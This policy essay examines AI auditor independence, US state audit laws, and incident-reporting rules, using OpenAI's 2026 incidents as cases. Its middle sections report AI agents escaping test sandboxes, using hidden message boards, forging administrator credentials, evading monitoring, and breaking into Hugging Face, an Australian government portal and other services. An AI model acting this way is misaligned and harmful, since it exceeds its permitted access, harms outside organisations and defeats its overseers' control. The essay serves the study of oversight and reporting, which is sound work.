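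The small number of AI developers and auditors is also a problem. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. With six developers and perhaps four competent auditors, a state could still assign auditors at random, but a bonus based on so few audits would largely reward luck. Random assignment could also send a team to a developer whose systems it doesn't understand. Each change of auditor reveals the developer's weak points to another group of outsiders, which was hardly a concern at a textile plant. Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping the same auditor for more than a year at complicated businesses.

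AI auditors are probably more honest than Gujarat's pollution auditors were. They work for a few well-known clients under close public attention, and many of them took up the work because they worry about AI. They are more likely to be too trusting, or to have too little access, than to invent a result. The Gujarat market was also so corrupt that almost any reform might have helped, so the 80% improvement there is a poor guide to what reform would achieve elsewhere.

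Honest reports led the plants to pollute less because the reports went to a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. An honest security audit may do much less to improve security if only the developer reads it.

### Ways to make auditors less dependent

The mildest remedy is to limit the auditor's other ties to the client. Since 2002, US law has restricted the consulting and other services that accountants may sell to listed companies they audit. This addresses the part of Andersen's income that looked most like a conflict of interest, but the auditor still depends on the client to renew the audit contract.

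Rotation weakens that incentive, because an auditor that must leave anyway has less to lose. The EU generally makes large listed companies change audit firms after ten years, while the US requires only that the lead partner change every five. Frequent rotation makes audits take longer. If half of a four-month security audit is spent learning how the developer's systems work, three years of audits take 12 months with a new team each year and eight with the same team. A single three-year appointment that the developer can neither end early nor renew would keep most of the time saved, and the auditor would not need to please the developer to keep the work.

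A central pool goes further by having a public body collect the money and pay the auditors. Six audits at $1 million each, plus re-checks that cost a fifth as much, would total $7.2 million a year, or $1.2 million per developer. Illinois's AI safety act already charges large frontier developers a share of the cost of running the act, and the legislature could collect audit fees in the same way. The body that runs the pool must also choose the auditors, or developers will still shop for lenient ones.

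Accreditation, in which an official body checks that auditors are competent, can keep out incompetent firms but does little to stop competent ones from staying silent about problems they find. Gujarat's auditors needed degrees in subjects such as environmental engineering and chemistry.

### An inspector for the auditors

Accounting has a permanent body that re-checks auditors' work, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The US Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron scandal. Until then, large accounting firms had mainly reviewed one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen, Enron's auditor, a clean review at about the time Enron went bankrupt.

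The board decides who may audit listed companies, and it can fine or ban those who do it badly. It inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and judge whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. A levy on listed companies and brokers pays for this, and the SEC appoints the board's members. Companies still choose their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the SEC supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

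Several studies suggest that the inspections improved audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) looked at foreign auditors of companies listed in the US, some of whom worked in countries that refused to let the board inspect. Auditors whom the board could inspect more often reported serious weaknesses in their clients' controls and warned that a client might not survive. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings after inspections began, presumably because they trusted the figures more. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market in the years around the reform, and that these tended to be worse than the firms that stayed.

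The board hasn't made audits reliable, however. It found that auditors had signed off without enough evidence in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023. That overstates the problem because inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, but it is still high after two decades of inspections. Inspectors can also be compromised. KPMG obtained confidential lists of its audits that the board planned to inspect, partly by hiring the board's staff, and revised some of its working papers. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and cheating on training exams.

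With six audits a year, a similar board for AI could examine all of them, so a leaked list of the audits chosen for inspection would be worthless. But the board would need the auditors' working papers, and the first American law to require such audits lets developers restrict what auditors may keep.

### The audit clause in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit requirement to large frontier developers, using the same revenue and computing power thresholds as California's SB 53. These companies must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later.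 The duty to publish and follow a frontier AI framework also starts on 1 January 2028, and the act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or after.

The developer chooses the auditor, who must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The act doesn't mention expertise in computer security, and no official body checks the auditor's qualifications. Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which are established in accounting but don't yet exist for frontier AI. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

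Under the act, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, so an auditor can't own shares in its client. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result, which rules out a bonus for a clean report. These rules don't stop the developer from replacing a critical auditor the following year. The act doesn't require developers to change auditors periodically, explicitly limit auditors' consulting work, or stop an auditor from taking a job with the developer the day after signing the report. It sets penalties for developers but none for auditors who do bad work.

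Auditors get all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. To protect secrets, the developer may require them to work on its premises and restrict taking notes or keeping copies. These precautions are sensible, but if the auditor keeps no evidence, nobody can re-check the audit later. The parties could solve this by sealing the evidence and storing it at the developer's offices.

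The report must explain whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. It must also list everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the methods and the kinds of information they used. The lead auditor signs it.

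### What the audit tests, and what the state sees

The Illinois audit checks whether a developer complies with the section of the act that requires the framework. Like California's SB 53, that section sets no minimum level of security, so a poorly protected developer could pass if it promised only "appropriate access controls" in its framework. The act's list of subjects for the framework doesn't include users' chats or the weights of released models, so an audit could ignore both.

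Two parts of the clause could make the audit more demanding. The assessment of internal controls might expose a weak system even where the framework is vague. The section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following the framework, so an auditor could reasonably compare the company's public claims with its records. The audit doesn't have to cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section.

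State officials may see no more of the report than the public does. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If they ask for access to the report, the act grants it "with redactions". The developer makes those redactions on the same grounds as under SB 53, which include protecting its cybersecurity. For example, it could legitimately redact a finding that one engineer could copy the weights.

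Another section is harder to reconcile with this because it exempts from freedom of information requests "any unredacted version" of an audit report that the agency or the attorney general holds. Legislators therefore seem to have expected the state to hold full copies sometimes. A developer could volunteer one, or the attorney general might get one through a lawsuit or general investigative powers. But the act gives the state no routine right to the full report, and only requires the developer to keep it for as long as the developer deploys a frontier model, plus five years. An amendment that let a few cleared officials read the report at the developer's offices would give the state access without creating another copy that could be stolen.

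### California and Virginia start with the auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire one. He cited "concerns raised in recent incidents" and asked the federal government to set national rules, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

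SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors the state has recognised as having expertise in AI risk. The agency must consider applicants' technical staff, methods and independence. It must also develop procedures for suspending recognised organisations for reasons such as conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in their own cybersecurity, the last a useful addition after the attacks on METR. Developers may pay these organisations market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a company's audit to a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

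According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. Legislators removed the commission and its standards in August.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that, auditors must register before they sell or carry out an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) has several rules that Illinois lacks. Auditors can't examine systems they helped to build, or assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit for the same company in the past 12 months. They must report anything within the scope that they didn't assess and any gaps in their access. They must also keep the evidence behind their results for ten years. That could be hard to do if one audit has to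 satisfy both states and the developer uses its right under Illinois law to restrict copies.

Legislators weakened one of these rules before passing the bill. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of finishing an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the developer can still write a favorable report and apply once the audit is finished.

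Registration is also much weaker than inspection. The agency may investigate when it receives a complaint and can remove an auditor from the register, but it doesn't have to re-check any audits. Licensed accountants are exempt from several rules if they follow their profession's standards, and the accountancy board handles complaints about them. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the cost of running an earlier version of the scheme at $5–10 million a year. Fees can't exceed the scheme's reasonable cost, but if 200 auditors shared $5 million, each would pay $25,000, which would be a serious expense for a small non-profit.

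Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology to recommend how the state could license AI auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027.

| Measure | Stage in December 2026 | Compulsory audit? | Who chooses the auditor | Check on auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Yes, yearly | Developer | None by the state |
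| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by 2028 | No | Developer | State can suspend or end recognition |
| California AB 1405 | Law; register due by 2029 | No | Developer | State can investigate complaints and remove auditors |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law; study under way | No | Not yet decided | Possible licence |
| California AB 1 | Bill | Yes, for large developers | State | State assigns the evaluators |

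### Too early, or too weak?

Business groups mostly object that governments are regulating a profession that barely exists. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a hearing on AB 1405 that the bill was "premature" because auditors have no objective standards. She warned that a register without such standards would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust". BSA, a software trade group, made a similar complaint about SB 813 and also objected to a state-specific framework.

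Bennett has a point about the register, because a registration number could mislead buyers in the same way as TRUSTe's privacy seal, even though the state must publish a notice that it doesn't endorse the auditors. But BSA also welcomed the removal of the provisions under which California would have written standards, and a state can't easily answer the complaint that standards are missing if it isn't allowed to write any. National standards would be better for companies that operate everywhere. The Illinois act lets a developer comply with a suitable federal rule instead, but only if that rule also requires independent audits.

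Supporters see the laws as a foundation. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investment group, called the two California bills complementary and the framework they establish "thoughtful and durable". Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it in a press release as voluntary and flexible. Pritzker defended the Illinois act by saying that Congress had failed to pass anything similar, the Daily Herald reported. A fixed date also gives firms a reason to train auditors, which they may not do while every audit is optional. Still, the enacted laws all leave the choice of auditor with the developer, which was the first thing the Gujarat experiment changed.

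### Evaluators assigned by the state

On 7 December 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign "embedded evaluators" to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, as well as before release.

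Her office argues that the public knows about recent losses of control over AI mostly because companies chose to report them, and that accountability can't depend on companies' willingness to do so. Mowshowitz supports the bill but thinks it has technical problems to fix. He lists the state's attorney general among its sponsors and several OpenAI employees among its supporters. He expects critics to say that rules for frontier developers protect those companies from competition, and replies that the rules would put them at a disadvantage. His reply is convincing for the largest developers, but less so for the smallest ones the evaluators would cover. If a team of evaluators cost $2 million a year and the developer had to pay, the cost would equal 2% of a $100 million research budget but 0.02% of a $10 billion one.

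If the state assigned evaluators, developers could not shop for a lenient one. The evaluators' independence would still depend on who paid them, who could remove them and whether anyone re-checked their work. They would help someone worried about chats or stolen weights only if their remit covered those concerns, because an evaluator who looks only for catastrophic risks may have no reason to examine the database of deleted conversations.

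People who work inside a company for years can also come to adopt its point of view. Duflo and colleagues cite Max Bazerman and co-authors, who argue that auditors closely involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even when they try. In 2014 Carmen Segarra, a former bank examiner whom the New York Federal Reserve had stationed at Goldman Sachs, released recordings in which her colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. The New York Fed rejected her account.

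Nuclear power is a more encouraging precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own resident inspectors at every operating plant, recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, and generally moves inspectors to another site within seven years. California could copy all three arrangements, although seven years would probably be too long because AI systems change much faster than reactors.

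## Finding out about security failures

An annual audit can't detect a break-in that happens the week after the auditors leave. Outsiders learn of such failures only if someone who knows about them discloses them, by choice or because a law requires it. Three security incidents at OpenAI became public in the summer and autumn of 2026, and OpenAI was the first to disclose only one. A hacker also broke into the company in 2023, and the public learned of it from a newspaper more than a year later.

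| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI found out | When the public found out | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 10–12 July 2026 | 19–20 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Posting of ChatGPT users' images | No date published | No date published | 25 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Intrusion into an Australian government website | 18 June 2026 | Mid-August | 23 September (US time) | Australia's prime minister |
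| Theft from OpenAI's internal forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | July 2024 | The New York Times |

### The attack on Hugging Face

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face noticed within days and shut them out. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion, but that the company didn't know which model the system used. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement.

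Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker but couldn't identify the developer, because only OpenAI's records could connect the attack to OpenAI. The commercial AI models Hugging Face first used to analyse its record refused to process real attack data, so it had to switch to a model it could run on its own machines.

OpenAI made that connection on 20 July, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they set off an alert on 19 July. OpenAI credits its own monitoring with the discovery, but Hugging Face's notice had been public for four days when OpenAI's staff worked out what had happened. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

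Some people at OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 5 July, after agents had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, but the leaders who handled it didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. They repaired the damaged service and restarted the tests. The attack on Hugging Face began a few days later. If a law had required OpenAI to report within hours of "discovery", it would have been unclear when discovery happened, because one team knew part of the story about six weeks before the attack.

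OpenAI also disclosed more over time. Its first post (OpenAI, 2026) described the attack and the testing environment. A week later, the company added that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, plus a few more during other tests. In August, it disclosed the early signs from May. Someone who read only the July post would have underestimated the problem. The later additions aren't suspicious in themselves, since investigations take time, and publishing early was better than waiting.

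### The users' images

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported 53 cases, all involving users who had not opted out of training on their data. The links weren't publicly listed, and hosting companies had removed most of the images. OpenAI's business customers were unaffected unless an administrator had opted in to training.

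The disclosure left out most of what an affected user would want to know. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) points out that the 53 cases might be 53 images or 53 users with several images each, and that OpenAI hadn't said whether the images showed real people or anything sensitive. OpenAI said the images had passed through a filter meant to break the link to their owners. That protects users' privacy, but it may make it hard for OpenAI to work out whom to warn.

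OpenAI didn't say when the postings were made or when it found them. The review that uncovered them began after the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI probably found them between late July and late September. Without the exact date of discovery, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI disclosed them promptly.

### The Australian government website

The agent that reached the Australian site was researching public spending on medicines during an internal OpenAI exercise, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). On 18 June it got into a portal run by the agency Services Australia for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Smalley and Greig (2026) noted in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the agent didn't reach anyone's medical records.

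OpenAI found the intrusion in mid-August while reviewing old training and testing records. On 10 September, it emailed a notice to a public inbox that Services Australia checked once a day. Staff read the email on 11 September, told the national cyber agency on 15 September and contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Guardian reports relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the intrusion the next day and expressed "extreme concern", according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026).

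If OpenAI found the intrusion on 15 August, it took 58 days to notice it and another 26 to tell anyone in Australia. The government then took 13 days to tell the public, for a total of 97 days. A stricter reporting deadline could have removed most of the 26 days, but it would not have shortened the first 58, because reporting deadlines normally start when a company discovers the problem.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of it. It said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, but had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. A careful company could easily make the same mistake, because errors in a first notice are embarrassing. But the owner of the affected system needs only a date and a web address to start checking logs and closing gaps.

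People still dispute whether the agent hacked anything. Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that archived versions of the site's code sent visitors to the data without asking them to log in. Albanese had said that the agent found a way around repeated refusals. When Martin's article appeared, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs, which might settle the question.

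### The 2023 theft that OpenAI kept quiet

In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They didn't tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no data about customers or partners and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government.

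These reasons have some merit, and many companies would have made the same choice. But a company is poorly placed to judge who a hacker works for, and investigators might have known more. Customers deciding whether to trust OpenAI with their secrets would also have wanted to know that a hacker had just stolen some of the company's. Hundreds of employees knew of the theft for about 15 months, while customers had no way to find out.

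OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 were faster and far more detailed. They were also harder to avoid, because the models had entered other organisations' systems, and those organisations might have discovered the intrusions themselves. Mills reported that researchers at Transluce said they had uncovered details of the Australian intrusion. Outsiders have no such chance to discover a theft that stays inside the developer's own network.

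### Tens of thousands of incidents

The day after OpenAI disclosed the posting of images, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that, according to unnamed sources, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models did something an evaluator would consider problematic. The behaviour included escaping sandboxes and trying to avoid monitoring.

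According to the article, some of the cases arose in tests where the companies were trying to make models misbehave. Its total also includes failed attempts, and most of the cases weren't known to have caused harm outside the company.

A count of incidents also means little without the number of times the models could have misbehaved. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs of one kind of test. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 attempts, and a million would produce 15,000. Mills' sources said that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a small percentage can add up to tens of thousands of incidents. But the 1.5% isn't a good estimate for all of a developer's tests, because it comes from tasks that the model couldn't solve without escaping.

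Comparing companies by raw counts would be even worse. Suppose one developer runs a million tests and finds bad behaviour in 1% of them, while another runs 20,000 and finds it in 10%. The first has 10,000 incidents and the second has 2,000, even though the second developer's models misbehave ten times as often.

The count also depends on how an incident is defined. The attack on Hugging Face was one incident, or more than 17,000 if every recorded action counts. As of mid-September, OpenAI had found roughly two dozen incidents of undesirable behaviour by its agents, according to a person cited by Reuters. That figure and the "tens of thousands" could both be accurate if they are based on different definitions. A useful report would give the number of events, the number of runs, the kind of test, and how many events affected a system outside the company.

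### Who has to report, and how quickly

Developers face two main kinds of reporting law. The newer kind covers severe harm from frontier models, while ordinary data-breach law covers personal information.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, police or another suitable authority |
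| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | A state office for AI |
| Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | The state |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents involving a model | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
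| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Breaches of personal data, unless they are unlikely to put anyone at risk | 72 hours | The data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high |
| California's data-breach law | Unauthorised access to certain kinds of personal data | 30 days after discovery | The people affected, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 of them in the state |

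The 15 days in California and the 72 hours in New York and Illinois attract most of the attention, but the definition of a critical safety incident matters more. In California it covers four situations:

- someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
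- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out the behaviour.

A "catastrophic risk" is the possibility that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

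Three of the four situations therefore require that someone has already been harmed. If a criminal gang copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it under the first situation until someone was hurt. By then the gang might have passed the weights to others, and investigators might never trace an injury back to the theft. This gap is strange because the same law requires the largest developers to describe how they protect their weights.

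The other states don't clearly close this gap. New York's legislature first passed a broader definition, which included theft or escape of weights that gave clear evidence of a greater risk of severe harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Amendments in 2026 replaced it with wording close to California's. The version the Illinois Senate passed also counts stolen weights only if death or injury follows. Later amendments may have changed that definition, so companies and officials relying on it should check the signed act.

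The EU code is broader. A developer that signs it, as OpenAI has, agrees to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the copying of model weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved. The report goes to officials, and the code doesn't require those officials to tell the public.

### Testing the incidents against the definition

Nobody died or was injured in the attack on Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so three of California's four situations don't apply. The last one might, because OpenAI's models evaded the controls meant to isolate them, communicated through hidden channels and forged administrator credentials, which looks like deception against the developer. They also carried out a cyberattack that no human directed, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

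The exemption for tests seems a poor fit here, though OpenAI could reply that the attack happened during a test of hacking ability, with the usual safeguards reduced. The test was meant to bring out attacks on a practice target, not to see whether models would escape from OpenAI's network and break into another company. OpenAI could argue more persuasively that getting around a control by force isn't deception. The act doesn't define "deceptive techniques", and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the term applies.

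If the duty applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report to the state was due by 4 August. California exempts these reports from public records requests, so outsiders can't look up whether OpenAI filed one.

The posting of users' images doesn't meet the definition, because nobody was injured and the stakes were far from catastrophic. Data-breach law may cover it, depending on facts that OpenAI hasn't published. American state laws mostly protect a name combined with something like a passport number or a medical record, so a photograph of someone's passport might qualify but a holiday photograph probably wouldn't. EU law protects information about any identifiable person, which can include a picture of a face. If any of the users were in Europe, OpenAI may have had 72 hours to notify a regulator.

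The Australian intrusion also seems to fall outside California's definition. The agent gained access it shouldn't have had, but nobody was hurt, and working around a website's refusals doesn't deceive the developer. Data-breach law doesn't fit well either. It makes whoever holds the data responsible for reporting a breach, because legislators assumed the intruder would be a criminal who wouldn't report anything. Here the intruder belonged to a company with a legal department, but only the victim might have had a duty to report, and it didn't know about the intrusion.

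| Event | California's definition | EU code of practice | Data-breach law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Arguable | Probably covered | Duty falls on Hugging Face, if personal data leaked |
| Users' images | Not covered | Possibly covered | Depends on the images and where the users live |
| Australian website | Not covered, on the known facts | Doubtful | No known personal data; any duty would fall on the agency |
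| Contact with US agency websites | Not covered | Unlikely | Not covered, on the known facts |
| The 2023 theft, if it happened today | Not covered | Unlikely | Not covered |

The EU column is uncertain partly because the AI Act applies to models on the market. An internal model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was apparently already available to customers, also took part.

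The last two rows are the clearest examples of events that no rule in the table obliges a developer to report. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) describes agents that read US Census data using public keys and reposted data from the SEC. Those events were minor, and a law requiring an urgent report about them would be excessive. The 2023 theft was more serious because a hacker took technical secrets from OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI developers. OpenAI could lawfully keep a similar theft quiet today unless some other law or a contract required disclosure.

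None of the three state AI laws requires a developer to notify an organisation that its model has broken into. OpenAI told Hugging Face and Services Australia anyway, and Mills reported that it had notified dozens of other organisations. Its competitors could choose not to notify the organisations affected. When regulators and state lawyers later pursued OpenAI over these events, they relied mainly on general consumer protection law.

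### Better triggers and faster first notices

The most obvious fix is to require developers to report certain events before anyone is hurt. An industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance has drafted a reporting scheme, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Members would report any case in which an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the probing is unauthorised. All three of OpenAI's 2026 incidents would probably qualify. However, the scheme is voluntary, and government agencies could take part only as observers.

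A legal version would need a trigger that is hard to dispute, such as a model in testing contacting an outside system that wasn't on its approved list and obtaining non-public data or changing something there. The developer can usually establish that from its own logs within days. If the trigger were a "hack" instead, a developer in OpenAI's position could spend weeks deciding whether the Australian website had been open to everyone.

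The first report can be short. The EU code asks for an initial report, then updates, then a final one, so a company can report quickly and give the full details later. OpenAI could have sent Services Australia a four-line notice in August and the full explanation in September.

The notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI sent its notice to a general email address, and the agency then took four days to alert the cyber authorities (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries within the government. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* examined the government's own arrangements as well as developers' reporting obligations. Developers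 and agencies could keep a list of emergency contacts and test it once or twice a year at almost no cost.

### Near misses and public summaries

Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, events that could have caused an accident but didn't. In the US, pilots and air traffic controllers send reports to a system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

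OpenAI's discovery in late May was a near miss of this kind. If the team had filed a report, an outside specialist could have read it in June and asked whether other agents were using the same route and whether anyone had closed it. That would have given someone another chance to notice the problem, but the attack in July might still have happened, because the specialist might have missed the importance of the early signs, as the people at OpenAI who saw them did.

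Aviation's anonymous reporting would be harder to copy for AI developers. The US has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so removing the company's name from a report about hundreds of agents attacking a website would do little to hide which company it was. A small group of officials with security clearances could receive the full reports, and other developers could receive a less detailed version later. Staff who file reports would also need protection from retaliation.

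From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must also publish an anonymised annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow that the first summary could contain none, even though it follows the year in which an AI model broke into Hugging Face. Readers might reasonably conclude that nothing had gone wrong. The summary would be much harder to misread if it also counted near misses and gave the number of test runs and the time from event to discovery.

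### Too many reports, or too little honesty

Officials reasonably worry that wide reporting duties will frighten companies into reporting everything, and that an important report can then get lost among trivial ones. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, the British data protection regulator received about 500 calls a week on its breach line and said about a third concerned breaches that didn't need reporting.

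If developers reported 30,000 events a year and each report took 20 minutes to read, an agency would need 10,000 hours of staff time, or about six full-time employees. It could afford six people, but they would spend nearly all their time reading about failed attempts in tests designed to provoke such attempts. A better rule would require a report within 72 hours when a model enters someone else's system or anyone copies weights without permission. A quarterly table of counts and rates would be enough for events that stay inside a test.

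The other objection is that broad disclosure duties penalize honest companies. OpenAI published its findings and soon faced investigations and lawsuits. Anthropic published its 1.5% figure, which then appeared in an article about tens of thousands of incidents. Managers at other companies will have noticed what happened. A developer that tests less, keeps fewer logs or defines "incident" more narrowly will have less to disclose.

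Legislators can reduce this problem without excusing the underlying failure. A 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure stops people from suing a company for submitting a report and prevents the report from being used as evidence. It doesn't protect the company from claims based on other records of what happened. An AI law could do the same, and set a much larger penalty for incidents that a company hides than for those it reports.

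It would also have to deal with companies that don't look for security failures. OpenAI discovered the Australian intrusion only because it reviewed old records after the attack on Hugging Face, and a competitor that never searched would have had nothing to report. After a serious incident, a developer could be required to search a fixed period of its training and testing records for similar behaviour, then tell the regulator how far back it searched and which systems it left out.

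## Using verified security in purchasing and insurance

Audit findings and incident reports affect a developer's income only if somebody acts on them. A large customer can refuse to sign a contract, and an insurer can charge a careless developer higher premiums. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot can only cancel, and usually can't tell whether another company is more secure.

### A procedure for business buyers

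Suppose a law firm with 300 staff wants an AI service to summarise its clients' documents. It should first decide which failures would hurt it. A leak of client files might ruin the firm, and an agent connected to its email could send a document to the opposing side. Theft of the developer's model weights would barely affect the firm, so it has little reason to pay for checks on how they are protected.

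The firm then rewrites each promise it relies on as a checkable claim and asks for evidence, starting with the strongest:

1. a test by the firm or an expert it hires, such as deleting marked documents and searching the supplier's storage for them a month later;
2. an independent auditor's finding on that exact claim, with its date, its scope and any problems still open;
3. a SOC 2 Type II report or penetration-test summary that covers the product the firm will use;
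4. records that the supplier has selected, such as logs or staffing figures;
5. a written promise.

The order matters because a supplier asked only for "security documentation" will probably just send a certificate. The firm can depart from the order when it has good reason, since a recent Type II report on the right product is better than an audit of the wrong one. If the supplier offers only a promise about a failure that could ruin the firm, the firm should keep those documents out of the service.

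The contract should then preserve the firm's ability to check the supplier's claims. Suppliers' drafts often use wording like that in the middle column below, which sounds helpful but commits the supplier to little.

| Subject | Weak wording | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | The supplier will give reasonable assistance | Once a year, and after any breach, an auditor chosen by the customer may test the systems that hold its data |
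| Breach notice | Without undue delay after confirming a breach | Within 72 hours of first suspecting that a person or an AI model has reached the customer's data, to a named contact |
| Changes | The supplier may update the service at any time | 30 days' notice before moving the data, adding a subcontractor or giving a model new permissions |
| Exit | The customer may export its data | The customer may leave without penalty if a security claim proves false; the supplier returns the data within 30 days and deletes its copies within 60 |

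Requiring notice only after a company confirms a breach can delay that notice for weeks, because the company may see warning signs long before it understands them, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack.

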